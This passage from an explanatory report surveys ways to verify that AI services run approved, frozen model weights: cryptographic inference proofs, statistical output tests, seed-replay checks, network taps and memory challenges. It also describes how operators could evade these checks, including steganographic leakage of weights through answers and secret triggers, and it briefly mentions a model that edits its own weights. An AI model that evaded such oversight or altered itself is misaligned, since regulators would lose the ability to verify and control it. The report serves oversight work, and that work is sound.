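Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, built Sable at about the same time. The FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

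| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights (about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Proving time | About 221 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one request of 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to normal use | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the running time |
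| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The relative overheads of FlashProve and Sable are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a widely used serving program and Sable's is its own engine. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

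With this much overhead, an operator could not reasonably prove every answer, because it would need dozens of extra GPUs for each GPU that serves users. Proving one answer in 1,000 with FlashProve would add only about 7% to 9% to the GPU time.

FlashProve's default setting proves less than its headline figures suggest. Solberg reports that each proof in this setting covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and if an operator cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stops. Solberg has an obvious interest in the comparison, but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs, zero knowledge and a protocol whose security has been checked by computer.

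A verifier still has to trust some software. The FlashProve team wrote its security proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Anyone can inspect the verifier's program, however, unlike the processor keys in an attestation. The proofs that FlashProve generates are built from hash functions, which Anthropic says makes them secure against quantum computers.

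Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Razzaq's list of uses includes letting regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. Anthropic calls its work "intermediate progress".

### The proved model is a converted model

Sumcheck needs exact whole numbers, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds at each step. The rounded results can vary with the software, the number of requests in a batch and the order in which the chip adds numbers. If this changes one token, the tokens after it can change too. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove that version's computation.

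The conversion changes the model's output. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scores 81.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6% for the original. For FlashProve, Solberg reports disagreement rates with the 16-bit model of 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text.

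Under a freezing rule, the whole-number version counts as a new version, like a quantized copy. Evaluators would have to test it and the operator would have to serve it, because a proof about a model that nobody uses is no use to a regulator. Serving it need not be slow. Solberg's engine matched the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version when answering one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed, although it took much longer to read the prompts.

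In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to avoid the conversion. The operator runs its usual floating-point model and records the intermediate results. A prover then picks random blocks of the calculation and proves that each result is within the rounding error expected for the committed weights. Song has tested full proofs mainly on small models. A proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

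Song's method is weak for enforcing a freezing rule because it tolerates large deviations. At the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch operators that save money by substituting a cheaper model, since a substitution affects nearly every block. An operator that had retrained only a few layers could stay below the limit. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of sampled checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, edits smaller than the permitted rounding error would pass.

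### Open weights and secret weights

Sable works without changes for models whose weights are public. Anyone can download the weights, repeat the conversion and recompute the commitment, so the verifier can check it without trusting the operator.

Sable's proofs would gradually reveal weights that are meant to stay secret. Its commitment stores the weights in an error-correcting code that doubles their length, so any half of the coded values is enough to recover the rest. Each proof reveals a few hundred randomly chosen values from every column of weights. Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model.

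A closed model therefore needs a hiding commitment, which mixes random values into the coded weights so that the revealed values disclose nothing about the original weights. The other messages in the proof need similar masking. Solberg describes each of these techniques as standard but has not yet combined them in Sable.

If the weights are secret, the operator must also prove, once per release, that every weight is in the permitted range, which for Sable is −127 to 127. The proof's arithmetic wraps around at a prime number of about 2.1 billion, as a clock wraps around at 12. Weights in the permitted range keep the sums inside the model too small to wrap, but an operator that had committed to enormous weights could make a sum wrap and pass off a wrong result as a right one. Public weights don't need this proof because anyone can see that they are in range.

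FlashProve already has a hiding commitment. Each commitment takes about 39 minutes to create and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the operator needs a new one. Because each one includes fresh random values, the new commitment would presumably look unrelated to the old one, and the regulator would need evidence that both were made from the approved weights. This problem would arise often for a large service that proved every answer, but rarely if it proved only a small sample.

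Sable's verifier has to see all the text that the model read, including any system prompt, but many companies keep their system prompts secret. Song's design commits to the hidden prompt along with the weights.

### Tying a proof to the registered model

A proof can be mathematically valid and still concern the wrong model. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) show this in *VRMaaS* with reward models, which score another model's answers. They took an ordinary proof of inference and swapped the details attached to it, such as the request it supposedly belonged to. The proof remained valid after all six kinds of substitution they tried.

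Their own system makes these details part of what the verifier checks:

1. The provider registers a commitment to the reward model's weights.
2. For each request, it creates an identifier by hashing the service, the requester, a fresh random number, and digests of the prompt and the response.
3. It computes the score and proves each step of the calculation. Further evidence links the weights used in those steps to the registered commitment.
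4. It packages the score and proof with the request identifier, the commitment, and identifiers for the checking program and the numerical settings.
5. An auditor checks the proof and rejects the package if any of these details differs from what was registered or requested.

This system rejected every substitution in the tests. Generating a package took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds for models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and checking one took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. The proof does not cover the initial conversion of text into numbers.

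Under a freezing rule, the regulator would hold the register, recording the commitment when it approved the model and comparing every later proof with that entry. Solberg also insists that the verifier must never get the commitment from the server it is checking. As with a hash of secret weights, somebody still has to confirm that the commitment matches the files evaluators tested.

### Recomputing a sample

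Repeating a calculation takes far less computation than proving it, but whoever repeats it needs the weights. Song points out that most recomputation schemes also require the full text and the random seed, none of which a closed model's customer has.

A design published in March 2026 keeps a proprietary model's weights hidden from the verifier by doing the recomputation inside trusted hardware. The operator records hashes of blocks of the computation as the model runs. A trusted execution environment then recomputes a sample of the blocks, and the verifier learns whether they match the recorded hashes.

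The check works only if the operator hands over the hashes before it learns which blocks are in the sample, and the environment confirms that its own weights match the reference hash. As with spot checks of a weights file, a small random sample would probably catch retraining but could miss a narrow edit.

Comparing hashes also works only if the recomputed results match bit for bit, which ordinary floating-point software does not guarantee on a different machine. The operator would have to use arithmetic that always rounds the same way, or the verifier would have to compare the values themselves and accept small differences, which again leaves room for small edits.

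Unlike a proof, recomputation in trusted hardware requires trust in the chip maker, its keys and firmware, and whoever has physical access to the machine. But it requires this trust only for the handful of machines that do the checking, which the operator and the regulator guard jointly. The servers that handle users' requests could be of any make and need no special protection. For a domestic regulator, this may well be a better choice than proofs, but a rival state that distrusts the chips would gain little from it.

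### Who chooses the answers?

A proof covers only the answer it comes with. An operator could answer some requests with the approved weights and prove those answers, then use a retrained model for the rest, and every proof would still be valid. Recomputation has the same gap if the operator decides which computations to record.

Someone other than the operator therefore has to choose which answers are proved. One way is to let any customer demand a proof after receiving an answer, which FlashProve allows because it generates proofs after the fact. A regulator could instead require the operator to commit to a log of all its answers, then choose a random sample to be proved. The operator could still leave answers out of the log, so customers would need a way to check that theirs are in it. The regulator would also see the sampled conversations, because the verifier of a FlashProve or Sable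 proof needs the question and the answer.

A missing proof would have to count as a failure, because otherwise an operator that had used the wrong weights could blame a fault. The rule would need some allowance for honest faults, since even an honest Sable operator cannot produce a proof if a number inside the model leaves its permitted range. Solberg found no such case in about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, so the allowance could be small.

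Even a proof for every logged answer would not establish the fourth original claim, that no other model is running. Song describes the proof as showing that the operator has a valid record of the calculation, not which GPU did the work. This kind of check would miss a second model whose answers reached neither the log nor a customer willing to complain.

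## Can an outsider detect changed weights from the model's answers?

Proofs and recomputation need the operator's cooperation, but a customer with an ordinary paid account can send questions and look for a shift in the answers. Asking the same question on two different days and comparing the replies usually fails as a test, because a model with unchanged weights can give different answers.

### Why the same weights give different answers

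Some of the variation is deliberate. Before choosing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random:

P(i) = e^(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/T)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

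*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

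Unchanged weights can give different answers to the same prompt because processors round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. Each answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. Usually this makes no visible difference, but when two tokens have nearly equal logits, it can change which one is higher.

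Software can avoid this by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, although Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimizing it. If an operator used such a system, a verifier with the same weights, type of chip and software could check that its answers were identical to the operator's. Otherwise the verifier has to rely on statistics.

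### Comparing answers with a reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The test then compares the answers in pairs, counts the positions where both have the same character, and calculates

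D = A + B − 2C

where A is the average match between two of the service's answers, B is the average match between two of the copy's answers, and C is the average match between one of each. If the models are the same, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate it many times.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the test accepted both full and 16-bit precision. One company's version of Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed.)

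A dishonest operator could make detection harder by sending only some requests to the altered model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed with this in mind. For each of 100 prompts from real conversations, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy. The tester scores each answer by how highly the copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's score falls among the other 100. If the models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts the positions should spread out evenly. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, it is hard for the operator to treat them differently.

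*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) describes a much simpler method that needs only one-word answers. Bruckner asked 165 models, in four languages, for random choices such as numbers, colours, cities and coin flips. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. The verifier compares how often each answer appears with the frequencies from a service it already trusts.

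| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Single-token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed from the service | About 250, of 50 tokens each | 100, of up to 30 tokens each | 600 single words, or 120 for a rougher check |
| Reference | About 250 answers from a trusted copy | 10,000 answers from a trusted copy, plus its logits | Answers from a trusted service |
| False alarms | 5% in simulations, 1% in the 2024 audit | 5% | 7.3%, or 10.6% with 120 answers |
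| Changes detected | Typically 77% for quantized or watermarked models | 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies, 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies | 92.7% of different models, or 89.4% with 120 answers |
| Cost | Under $1 per audit | 100 paid answers, plus running the copy | About $0.21 per model in the main survey |

These detection rates are not directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues averaged theirs over every possible mixture of honest and altered answers, including those with hardly any altered answers. Bruckner measured how well the method tells whole models apart, which is much easier than detecting a small change to one model. The single-token method also detects differences between providers. Of 34 pairs of services offering the same model, ten differed from each other more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did.

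For a rule that freezes a model's weights, further training matters more than quantization. Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on 1,000 examples. After one pass through them, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues also detected retraining on 500 examples within the first pass. Training a model on one subject evidently changes its answers on others, so the verifier doesn't have to guess what the operator trained it on. But both results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

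### Replaying the random choices

Many different answers can look typical of the same model, which gives a dishonest operator some room. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this room with a method called Token-DiFR, which repeats the operator's random choices. The operator and the verifier share a seed, a number that determines every random number the software will use. Much serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

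zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The noise gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is selected with exactly the probability given by the earlier formula. With the same seed, both sides get the same noise, so if they also run the same model, only rounding can make their totals differ.

The check works as follows:

1. The operator returns its answer.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again.
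3. At each position, it recreates the noise and finds the token v with the highest total.
4. It compares v with the operator's token c:

score = min(z_v − z_c, Δ)

The cap Δ stops a single extreme value from dominating the result. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.

Here is an invented example with three tokens at temperature 1. All the totals are the verifier's own.

| Operator's token | Logit + noise | Verifier's choice | Logit + noise | Score |
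|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 9.10 + 0.40 = 9.50 | Berlin | 9.10 + 0.40 = 9.50 | 0 |
| has | 6.90 + 0.60 = 7.50 | is | 6.20 + 1.31 = 7.51 | 0.01 |
| old | 5.50 + 0.70 = 6.20 | many | 8.00 + 1.20 = 9.20 | 3.00 |

The mismatch on the second token is almost certainly rounding noise, because a shift of just over 0.01 would reverse the order. The third mismatch is suspicious because rounding would have to shift the totals by 3 to cause it. In tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, about one in 1,000 tokens from an honest server scored above 0.12, while at least one in 100 from a 4-bit copy scored above 1.04. Honest servers very occasionally produce a score as high as 3, so the verifier averages over many tokens before accusing anyone.

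Averaging the scores of 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit quantization. In more than 99.9% of comparisons, a batch of tokens from the 4-bit copy scored higher than one from the unaltered model. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took a few thousand tokens to detect. The researchers tested quantization and faults in the random choice of tokens but not further training, so it is unclear how much retraining would be needed for the method to detect it.

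Most tokens give Token-DiFR little evidence, because over 98% of them match exactly when the operator is honest, and often more than 95% match when it isn't. A second method, Activation-DiFR, also uses activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates on the way to the logits. The operator multiplies a list of activations *a* by a grid of random numbers P, which both sides generate from a shared seed, and sends the result P*a*, a much shorter list. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two lists. Activations differ slightly even when the tokens match, so two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with the same accuracy.

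However, Activation-DiFR does not show which model wrote the answer. An operator could write it with a retrained model, then run the approved model over the finished text and send the activations from that run. Karvonen and colleagues point out that running both models would cancel the savings from using a cheaper one. That is a good deterrent for an operator trying to save money, but an operator that breaks a freezing rule to get a better product may be willing to pay for both.

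Both methods work best when the operator and the verifier use the same equipment. For Llama 3.1 and a small Qwen model, mixing chips and serving software made almost no difference to Token-DiFR. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, an honest operator using one alternative serving program scored about as high as an operator using 8-bit working memory. Even without that program, differences between chips hid a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in batches of 10,000 tokens, though a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it on matching equipment. A regulator planning to use Token-DiFR should therefore find out which chips and software the operator has and use the same ones.

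The operator must also disclose how its software chooses tokens and let the verifier set the seed. At temperature zero there is no noise, so neither is necessary, but an operator could then use the approved model only for temperature-zero requests.

### Who could hold the copy?

Anyone can keep a reference copy of an open model. The operator of a closed model can run Token-DiFR on its own service, which would be a sensible way to find faults but gives outsiders no evidence they can check. A regulator or government testing institute could hold a copy of a closed model, though that copy could be stolen.

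It might be better to keep the copy in a trusted execution environment that the operator and the regulator jointly guard, as in the recomputation scheme described earlier. The environment would replay a sample of answers and report only the scores.

Bruckner's method does not require the weights because its reference is a trusted service, such as the developer's own. It helps a customer who suspects a reseller, but not a regulator who suspects the developer.

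The regulator could also save the approved version's answers to several thousand prompts while evaluators test it, then later send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers. Nobody outside the company would need the weights. But if the operator kept a record of the prompts, it could recognise them later and send them to the approved model. The evaluators would therefore have to run the tests somewhere the operator cannot log the prompts.

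### Comparing a service with its own past answers

A customer can also record some of the service's answers and compare them with later ones, without the regulator or a reference copy. Gao and colleagues' test can work this way, but running it every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 14 cents a year in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

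They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with its log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate with server load, so the test compares their averages over several requests. On models with up to 8 billion weights, it could detect one step of further training on a single conversation. Training an adapter was much harder to detect. In one small model, a step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training. (Zhu and colleagues did detect adapters, but the learning rate in their training was 100 times higher.)

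The researchers then monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could contact through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out the cheapest version of the test there.

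Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that uses only the model's answers. They look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding noise makes the model return sometimes one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie. They find these prompts by sending many short random ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. About three-quarters of the 131 services they tried had at least one such prompt. The monitor then sends five of these prompts three times each, and a token that appears or disappears suggests a change.

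Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. When the researchers retrained models for a single step, the test scored the altered version as more changed than the original in 87% of comparisons. In a 23-day trial on 53 live services, they found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. On a fully deterministic service, the tied prompts would presumably always produce the same answer, but then any new answer at temperature zero would be evidence of a change.

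A customer's own recording cannot show that the service was running the approved version when the recording was made. If the operator swapped the model before the first recording, every later comparison would show no change.

### Changes that rarely show

Ordinary retraining slightly alters most of a model's answers, so even a prompt as simple as "x" can reveal the change. An operator trying to avoid detection could make a change that affects very few answers, or route only a few requests to the altered model.

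Suppose the change shows on a fraction p of prompts. The chance that one random probe misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent probes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection, this must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. As with spot checks of a weights file, about 300 probes are enough to detect a change that shows on 1% of prompts, but detecting a change that shows on 1 in 10,000 prompts takes about 30,000.

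Recognising a changed answer is harder than paying for the probes. At the average price Bruckner paid, 30,000 one-word answers would cost a little over $3, although long answers would cost far more. The verifier can expect only about three of those 30,000 answers to reveal the change, and if its test for a single answer gives a false alarm 1% of the time, those three will be mixed in with about 300 false alarms. Token-DiFR would help because a very high score on one token stands out much more than an answer that merely seems unusual.

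Random probes are very unlikely to find a secret trigger. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain string of ten random letters, even a verifier who knew the trigger's format would need more than 400 trillion random guesses for a 95% chance of finding it. Random probes also fail if the operator serves the altered model only to selected customers, because the verifier's account would never receive it. The verifier would then have to check answers that those customers had received.

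### When the weights are not to blame

A failed output test means that the answers have changed, but the cause may be something other than the weights. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Moonshot AI tested companies that serve its model Kimi K2, some matched its reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of tool use. Scores like these could come from quantized weights or from software that formats tool requests incorrectly.

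A model's answers can change because of a server fault, even if its weights stay the same. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's server software kept it from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Anthropic's infrastructure bugs that year affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. An output test might well have detected the problem sooner, but a regulator that treated the result as proof of new weights would have wrongly accused Anthropic of changing the weights.

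Much smaller faults can also trigger an alarm. Zhu and colleagues ran a version of Gao and colleagues' test on one Mistral service, and it reported a difference every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the rate of reported differences fell to 21%. Karvonen and colleagues found two Llama services that differed noticeably from their reference, and both were using an old chat template.

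A regulator could therefore run inexpensive output tests continuously and follow up with a hash check or an attestation when the answers appear to have changed. If the hash still matches, the operator should look for a fault in its software or settings. If the operator refuses the check, the regulator has an unexplained statistical anomaly and a reason to send inspectors.

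## How could inspectors check a data centre without seeing the weights?

Inspectors who enter a data centre can count the servers and read their serial numbers, but they cannot tell by looking which weights the servers hold. They need a record of what the servers have run that the operator cannot rewrite. The operator will want the record not to reveal its model. Most proposals for such a record are by researchers thinking of treaties between rival states, so they assume a more determined cheat than a domestic regulator would usually face.

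### Snapshots from the chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep a record of the weights they hold. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) The aim was to enforce rules on very large training runs:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage.
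2. The firmware hashes the copy. It saves the hash on the chip or sends it, signed, to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the operator supplies records of the training run behind those weights. The two sides then check, without exposing the model, that the run would have produced them.

The timing of snapshots has to be random because an operator that knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch one very large training run among ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

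To enforce a freezing rule, inspectors must detect much smaller changes, such as a few hours of retraining, which this system would miss while they were happening. But Shavit notes that firmware could take the same snapshots during inference. Step 4 would then be much easier, because the operator would only have to show that each snapshot is part of the approved version. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip would have about a 95% chance of recording altered weights if it held them for 30 days, and about a 10% chance if it held them for one day.

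The proposal needed firmware that nobody had written and security features that many existing chips lack. The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. The record is only as trustworthy as the chip that makes it, so researchers have since proposed ways to make it outside the chip.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the think tank RAND, would have operators declare in confidence which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they run on them. A verifier then has four things to establish:

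- The operator really did the computing it declared.
- What it declared obeys the rules.
- Its known clusters did no other large-scale work.
- It has no hidden clusters.

A scheme is roughly as strong as the weakest of these checks, since a cheat will choose whichever is easiest to evade. Under a freezing rule, the second check is simple because it only requires comparing the declared model's hash with the reference hash. The other three are as hard as under any other rule.

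Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle support all four checks. Some of them are much better than others at revealing changed weights:

| Layer | What it could reveal about changed weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model produced an answer | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Whether recorded answers fit the declared model | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
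| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-execution | Re-execution can expose a different model; sensors can expose large undeclared jobs | Small jobs disappear in the measurement error |
| Whistleblowers | That somebody changed the weights or runs a second model | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | The same | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | The same, without the operator's cooperation | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

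Power meters are of little use for detecting a secret substitution of weights, because a retrained model should draw about the same power as the original. Security features in the chips would give the most precise evidence, but if the existing features prove too weak, the chips will need replacing. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100s would cost $120 billion. Network taps, by contrast, can be added to machines that are already running.

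### One request through a monitored data centre

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system built around network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Suppose a programmer sends a question to CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, and CodeBot runs on a group of a few hundred AI chips with a single monitored link to the outside:

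1. The question arrives over the link and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers and engineers' login sessions.
2. The tap cuts this traffic into chunks and hashes each one, without working out where a question or an answer begins.
3. The hashes go to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, and the operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
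4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with an index that says which hashes belong to which request.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated set of machines inside the data centre.
6. The operator gives those machines the matching traffic, the weights, and details of the hardware and software that produced the answer.
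7. At least three machines take part: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each hashes the traffic again, compares the result with the recorded hashes, and reruns the model on the question.
8. The machines compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides. If nothing is wrong, it need contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

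The weights go into the isolated machines but never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The verifier's staff see neither the weights nor the programmer's question.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The parts that both must trust are simple optical ones, such as the splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together. Either side can examine it under a microscope. The rerun still needs fast AI chips, possibly from a maker that the verifier distrusts. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small, simple computer give the fast chip the question but not the recorded answer, so that a rigged chip cannot forge a match.

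The rerun must also account for rounding differences, which make identical weights give different answers. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the batch size and other settings so that software can reproduce the original chip's arithmetic exactly. This has worked for one model with 4 billion weights, but the software is a proof of concept and nobody has yet made it fast.

### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

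Taps are useful only if the operator cannot send hidden information past them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap that also alters the traffic to prevent this. Network packets have fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, so an operator could hide a message in them. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, so that neither controls them. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also encode a message.

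A cheat could still smuggle data out through the model's answers. If the rerun tolerates small differences, the cheat can encode about 0.1 bits per token by nudging the choice of words. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the cheat controls every answer. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage.

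Hidden messages are a smaller problem for a rule that freezes weights than for a ban on secret research, because a retrained model's answers to the public must pass through the tap, where the verifier can pick them for a rerun. The danger is that the operator trains a new version inside the monitored building and smuggles it out to run elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues also leave messages entering the data centre unrestricted, so an operator could secretly send in instructions for changing the weights.

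### Recognising an approved model, and spotting training

To test whether a model is on an approved list, the isolated machines would hash the weights the operator supplied, look for the hash on the list, and confirm that these weights produce the recorded answer. The rerun is necessary because a matching hash could belong to a file that no server uses. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests a registry that stores each model's fingerprint with its evaluation results. This registry could serve as the list.

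A rerun can still miss a narrow edit that leaves the sampled answer unchanged. Cankaya therefore suggests that the operator also record hashes or short summaries of the model's activations, much as in Activation-DiFR. The summaries could depend on random values that the verifier supplies while the model is running. The operator would then have less time to produce them afterwards with the approved model.

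The same records help inspectors distinguish inference from training. If the operator declares that a group of chips spent an hour answering questions, the questions and the unchanged weights should account for nearly all the data those chips sent over the link. Training produces other traffic, such as saved copies of new weights, which the declared work would not explain.

But a small training job could run entirely within one group of chips and send nothing out. The taps would record nothing suspicious until the data centre began using the new weights to answer users, when random reruns should start to fail. This is late, although a rule about deployed weights would not be broken until then. To catch the job sooner, a verifier could compare the number of tokens the chips produced with the number they could have produced, and ask what the chips did in the spare time. It could also tap the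 links between chips, but these carry far more data and are harder and more expensive to monitor.

Inspectors could also classify jobs by their physical traces. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which an inspector built on Anthropic's Claude used measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to tell training from inference. Baker and colleagues consider high-level measurements like these too coarse to settle any of their four checks alone. Inspectors using this method would probably also miss a model that edits its own weights without a training run, like the one Fan and colleagues tested.

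### Timed questions about memory

Memory challenges are meant to show what is inside the servers, whereas taps record what leaves them. The verifier's device queries randomly chosen places in a server's memory and times the reply. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own working memory takes around 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and a very fast disk takes about 3,000. A slow reply therefore suggests that the data is not where the operator said it was.

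Under a freezing rule, the verifier would ask about random blocks of the approved weights. It could do this without seeing the blocks, by receiving hashes of the replies and having the isolated machines check them later. Quick, correct replies would show that the approved weights are in that server's memory, but not that the server is using them, because an operator could keep the approved version to answer the verifier and run a retrained one for users.

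A different kind of challenge could rule out a second copy. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random noise, which nobody can compress, and then asks the machine questions about it. Correct, fast replies show that the memory has no room for anything else. A server cannot do useful work in this state, and Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group of chips takes tens of minutes and filling its disks takes hours. A regulator could still use the method as an occasional reset by wiping the machines, watching the operator load the approved weights from a checked file, and relying on taps from then on.

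Much of this is untested. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a timing device on the network distinguished one server's memory from its neighbour's. Most earlier experiments put the device next to the memory, which in a data centre could mean buying one for every server. The questions also have to be unpredictable, or the operator could copy the data across before the questions arrive. Nobody has established how much data could survive a wipe in storage that the operator cannot fully erase, and an adapter would need little space.

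The engineering company Amodo Design is in the early stages of experimenting with wiping memory. Memory challenges are optional in Cankaya's design, and for now a regulator should treat them as optional too.

### Why a small sample can deter

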